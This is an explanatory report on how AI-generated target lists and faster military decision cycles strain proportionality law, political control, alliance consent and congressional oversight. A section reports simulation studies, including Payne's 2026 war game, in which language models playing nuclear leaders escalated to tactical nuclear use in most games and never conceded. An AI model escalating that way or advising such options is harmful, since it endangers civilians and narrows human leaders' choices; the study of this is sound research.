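The law permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't oblige anyone to attack every lawful target. Armies have held back for moral and practical reasons, and because they couldn't find enough targets. Shany and Shereshevsky think the law has implicitly depended on this restraint. Shereshevsky compares analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year with AI that finds 50 a day. If each strike is expected to kill two civilians, and that isn't excessive for any single strike, attacking every target would kill about 200 civilians a year with the analysts' list and 36,500 with the AI's. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so it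 doesn't directly limit the total.

The reported Israeli increase is even larger. According to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, analysts used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Habsora system generated up to 100 a day, as many as the analysts had identified in two years.

Shereshevsky discusses a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on such software. Courts could presume that a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or the law could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high-value, and that defenders might put more of their soldiers among civilians to exploit the limit. The same bombing, killing four civilians, could also be legal if an analyst found the target but illegal if software did, which would give armies a reason to hide their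 use of AI.

How much of the destruction AI causes is also uncertain. GRIP says that Gaza might have suffered the same destruction without it, given the scale of Israel's retaliation, and Shereshevsky calls this an open question. Even without AI, an army determined to bomb heavily can lower its targeting standards or hire more analysts. Strikes also require aircraft and bombs, so a target list a hundred times longer doesn't produce a hundred times as many strikes.

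A longer target list could help civilians if an air force can strike only a fraction of it. If planners have 50 targets and aircraft for 20, Article 57 requires them to choose those that endanger civilians least when the military advantage is similar. Existing law can also limit harm as the number of strikes grows, because each strike tends to bring less military advantage as a campaign continues. Killing the tenth rocket engineer may cripple a programme, but killing the five-thousandth junior guard changes very little, so the law should tolerate less civilian harm as the advantage falls. This protects civilians only if commanders reassess the advantage for each strike instead of applying one casualty limit to a whole class of targets.

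## Political control when decisions are fast

A lawful strike can still work against the purpose of a war, which political leaders are responsible for setting. Political control is the power of accountable civilian leaders to set and revise how force is used, and to stop its use. They exercise it through headquarters whose work AI is speeding up.

### Five ways to control a campaign

Suppose a government orders an air campaign because a neighbouring country is firing rockets at its cities. The government has five main ways to control what its air force does.

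| Means of control | What the government might decide | How a faster cycle can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| War aim | Stop the rocket fire, but leave the neighbour's government in place | Staffs keep striking after the rockets stop |
| Rules of engagement | Pilots may attack launchers but not police stations | Events overtake the rules before ministers can revise them |
| Approval levels | The defence minister approves every strike in the capital | Commanders get the authority in advance because asking takes too long |
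| Limits on civilian harm | The minister decides on any strike expected to kill more than five civilians | Hundreds of smaller strikes add up without reaching her |
| Power to pause | All strikes stop at 18:00 for ceasefire talks | More strikes happen before every crew gets the order |

In February 1991, American bombs killed hundreds of civilians in a Baghdad shelter that planners had taken for a command bunker. Senior American commanders then began approving targets in the city themselves, and strikes there almost stopped. They could review the targets themselves partly because the Baghdad list was short enough for one general to read.

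Political leaders can also interfere too much. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch on Tuesdays, and American officers have complained about it ever since. A defence minister doesn't need to pick the launchers, but she does need to decide whether the campaign should widen, pause or end before her forces' actions decide it for her.

### When events get ahead of the government

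Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate or a machine advance authority to use force under stated conditions. Suppose the minister tells the air commander on Monday that he may hit any launcher that has just fired on a city. On Wednesday a foreign mediator arrives in a border town, and a launcher fires from two streets away. A strike would meet Monday's conditions, but the minister would have forbidden it. A commander with an hour to spare would probably have phoned her, but nobody does if the software sends the fire order within three minutes.

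Consulting a minister also takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster, which makes it the obvious step to cut. If it takes 40 minutes to reach the minister, brief her and answer her questions, the call adds less than a quarter to a three-hour process but triples the length of a 20-minute one.

Fast targeting can also take a campaign beyond its war aim before political leaders review it. At the later pace of the Iran campaign, about 330 targets a day, forces would strike about 2,300 targets between weekly cabinet meetings. Suppose the aim is to stop a neighbour's rocket fire, and the fire stops two days after a meeting. The staff still has a ranked target list, and with the launchers gone, barracks, fuel depots and bridges are at the top. Each may be a lawful target, but by the next meeting the neighbour's government may think the campaign is meant to destroy its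 army and start fighting for survival.

Stopping strikes is the one step where a faster system can clearly strengthen political control. At 330 strikes a day, a ceasefire order that takes three hours to reach every crew comes too late to prevent about 41 strikes. A network that sends fire orders in minutes can send a ceasefire order just as quickly, provided the headquarters has practised stopping strikes.

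### How fear of waiting could start a war

A more serious worry is that speed could cause a war that nobody chose. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each side fears that it will lose something vital if it waits for the other to move.
2. So each gives commanders or machines the authority to act early.
3. With more people and machines able to fire, and less time to check, an accident becomes more likely.
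4. The other side's equally fast system reacts before anyone can explain the accident.
5. So the two sides can end up in a war that neither wanted.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the first premise in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to shoot.

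A simple calculation shows when this fear becomes dangerous. Suppose a government would lose *a* by attacking first and *b* if the enemy attacked first, while peace costs nothing. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *q*, waiting costs *q* × *b* on average. Attacking first then looks better when

q > a/b

If *a* is 80 and *b* is 100, the government would have to be more than 80% sure of an attack. If a surprise attack could destroy its missiles on the ground, so that *a* is only 30 while *b* is still 100, it would have to be only more than 30% sure. Both governments can make this calculation, so one side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid.

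The first premise therefore depends heavily on which forces each side has. Missile submarines that would survive any first strike make waiting much safer. Faster staff work doesn't change that, but AI that helped an enemy find the submarines would.

The second premise has historical support. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Governments may also delegate to make their threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

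The third premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each of two rivals has 20 posts authorised to fire, and each post has a one in 1,000 chance per day of firing on a false alarm. Over a 13-day crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 41%. If people catch nine in ten false alarms before anyone fires, the chance falls to about 5%.

The fourth premise is the least certain. White warns of a possible mechanism, in which algorithms react to each other, and Payne cites James Johnson's similar concern that compressed timelines and opaque machine reasoning could undermine careful signalling. But no war has yet started this way. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The case shows how useful a sceptical person can be, but also that an alarm need not lead to an attack. The argument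 is strongest for two nuclear rivals with vulnerable forces close together, and much weaker when one side can't strike back quickly.

### When faster staff work gives leaders more time

Faster staff work could also make a crisis safer. If leaders have to respond within *D* minutes, the staff needs *S* minutes to work out what is happening, and carrying out the decision takes *E*, then

time for leaders = D − S − E

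Suppose missiles will arrive in 30 minutes, the staff needs 20 minutes for its work, and carrying out an order takes five. Leaders then have five minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff's work to five minutes, leaders have 20, which is enough to ask whether a second sensor confirms the warning.

This works only if the deadline stays the same. If the enemy responds by moving missiles closer, so that they arrive in 15 minutes, leaders are back to five minutes. The staff must also give leaders the time it saves instead of using it on more targets. Leaders also need forces that will survive the wait, or they will still feel pressure to act in the first minute.

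A government can influence the second of these conditions with a rule. If software cut the air planning cycle from 72 hours to 60, ministers could reserve the 12 hours saved for a review of whether the next day's strikes still served the aim. Without such a rule, commanders would have good reason to use the time themselves.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case in which delay helped. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. This quick staff work gave him time, because most of the missiles were not ready to fire and the Soviets did not know he had found them.

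On the first day, the discussion leaned towards an air strike. Over the following days, Kennedy and his advisers moved to a naval blockade, which he announced on the 22nd. Payne puts the group's recorded deliberations at 43 hours. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said he probably would not have chosen as prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours.

He also lacked important facts. Decades later, Soviet officials revealed that their force in Cuba had numbered about 42,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and had tactical nuclear warheads. An air strike followed by an invasion could have met nuclear weapons that neither he nor his advisers had planned for.

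On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2. They couldn't reach their commander and the aircraft was about to leave, so they fired without approval from Moscow. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States would attack the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held back. An automatic system with the same instruction would have bombed the site that day. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles from Cuba, after Kennedy had promised not to invade and had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

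Soviet crews used the delay to get their missiles ready, and an air strike became more dangerous each day. Kennedy was also lucky. But the delay gave him a better option and gave Khrushchev time to accept it, and faster processing of the photographs would have provided neither.

### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders consult AI during a crisis, its advice could matter as much as its speed. The first experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. In one, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. In another, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes in how the scenario was framed.

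In a more elaborate test, published in February 2026, Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, without a numbered scale.

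The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Strategic nuclear threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its move with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did to imitate an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident is much more dangerous when a player has already escalated that far.

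GPT-5.2 escalated much further when its games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

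Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference. A deadline that makes defeat final also gives a losing player good reason to gamble. The study had no human players for comparison, and the models played leaders in a game rather than advising real ones.

For a decision aid, the most important result is that no model made a concession in any of the 21 games. The models never used the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. The Cuban missile crisis ended with a concession over Turkey, and a president whose staff relied on one of these models for options might never have seen that option. A staff could require every list of options to include a concession and a pause, though a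 model could still present both in a way that made them look foolish.

Newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends testing of frontier models from escalation to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers, under a provision of the 2026 defence act summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act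 for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate". A larger gap is that it covers weapons, which largely excludes software that ranks targets for a person to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, though officials would have to decide which software counts, as with legal reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse the existing categories.

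In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a chance to loosen the rules.

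The Pentagon's plans for using autonomy are moving quickly. Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, a less reliable source, relays Western press reports that revised US targeting doctrine foresees a possible shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human control (*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用*, 2026).

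Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. A congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The January memorandum and the Anthropic dispute

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 was one of three memoranda that set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. In the strategy, the Department of War accepts imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. A civilian leader made this decision, so it is an exercise of political control, which keeps someone accountable for the choice but doesn't make it cautious.

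The memorandum also called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside Maven, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February and March the Pentagon moved to cut the company off. The June presidential memorandum backed the Pentagon's position. It directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling or materially altering military AI systems without government approval, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

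The government has a good argument that voters never chose a software company to decide how their country fights, and a supplier that could switch off a system in mid-battle would be dangerous. But a term allowing "any lawful use" restricts only what the law already restricts, and the law barely covers software that ranks targets. A company may know that its model is unreliable at a task. It makes sense to let elected officials decide which uses are permitted, while requiring suppliers to report where their models fail and commanders to record why they used them anyway.

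### Confidence thresholds and circuit breakers

Leaders who can't approve each strike can still set limits for the software to enforce, such as forbidding a strike on a vehicle unless the estimated chance that it is a launcher is at least 98%. If the estimates are accurate and every target only just passes this threshold, about 20 of 1,000 strikes will be wrong. If the air force strikes 10,000 vehicles instead, about 200 will be wrong. Voters and foreign governments react to that total, which the threshold alone doesn't limit. To keep it at about 20, ministers would have to raise the threshold to 99.8% or limit the number of strikes.

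A circuit breaker can limit the total number of expected civilian deaths. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. An air force could similarly suspend a class of strikes when expected civilian deaths reach a set number or when someone reports a hit on a school. Someone senior to the commander whose strikes were suspended should decide whether to resume them.

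An enemy could trip such a breaker with false reports, so it should apply to planned attacks but not to air defence. It also does nothing until somebody notices the harm. Ministers could therefore make the authority itself expire, for example every 72 hours unless they renew it. Forces would then stop by default if the aim had changed and nobody had time to tell them. Renewal could become a formality, but it would still make ministers harder to bypass than a single approval in the first week would.

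### Consent among allies

NATO's governing council decides by consensus, which requires that none of its 32 members object. If each capital independently had a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all 32 would do so would be about 3%. Allies therefore can't approve individual targets at the pace of a modern air campaign.

In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO's 19 members approved broad phases of the campaign, and leading governments could still object to sensitive targets. American commanders complained that this caused delays, but the alliance held together throughout the 78-day campaign. Individual countries can also refuse to let their aircraft or bases be used in a strike, a power that officers call the red card.

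A faster cycle makes the red card harder to use, because an ally needs time to understand a proposed action before refusing it. The software tags that keep a country's images out of NATO's targeting workflow could also block a strike that relies on a base whose owner hasn't agreed, but they can only enforce restrictions that a government has thought of in advance.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

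Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable commitment. Nobody can easily verify these promises, because the relevant software is secret, but states give up little by making them, and officers can cite them as grounds to refuse a dangerous proposal.

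How well human-in-the-loop rules protect political control depends on their wording. The Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision, as well as for those critical to executing it. Trump's June memorandum rescinded those rules, though other policies or the memorandum's classified annex may keep the requirement.

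The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. A launch ban is worth having, but a president with ten minutes to decide depends on the information staff present. If software has already labelled the radar tracks as missiles and ranked the possible responses, the human decision may add little.

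### Congress after the Iran campaign

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. The Iran campaign hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. At that pace, a president could meet both deadlines and still finish most of a war before Congress had to vote.

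Congress has mainly used the annual defence bill to exert control. Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both chambers' versions reflect efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the 2026 act had already created a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models.

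The Senate committee's draft goes further. According to Liang, it would require systems to let operators intervene or stop them, provide fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. A House subcommittee's text, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The Senate draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators that the Republican majority accepted, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

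Records of target selection would be the most useful of these measures. If the military had a standing duty to keep them, members of Congress still waiting for the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike could at least ask for a specific file. Near misses matter too, because when staff at one headquarters find nine schools on their target list before a strike, other headquarters need to know what they learned.

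The draft bill assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems under realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill was not yet law in early December, and the two chambers still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

Congress could slow a campaign already under way by tying its oversight to the number of strikes as well as the number of days. The testing rules and the records would not do this. Congress could require a report after every 1,000 targets, stating the current aim and how striking the next 1,000 would serve it. In Iran, a report would have been due on the first day and about every three days after that.
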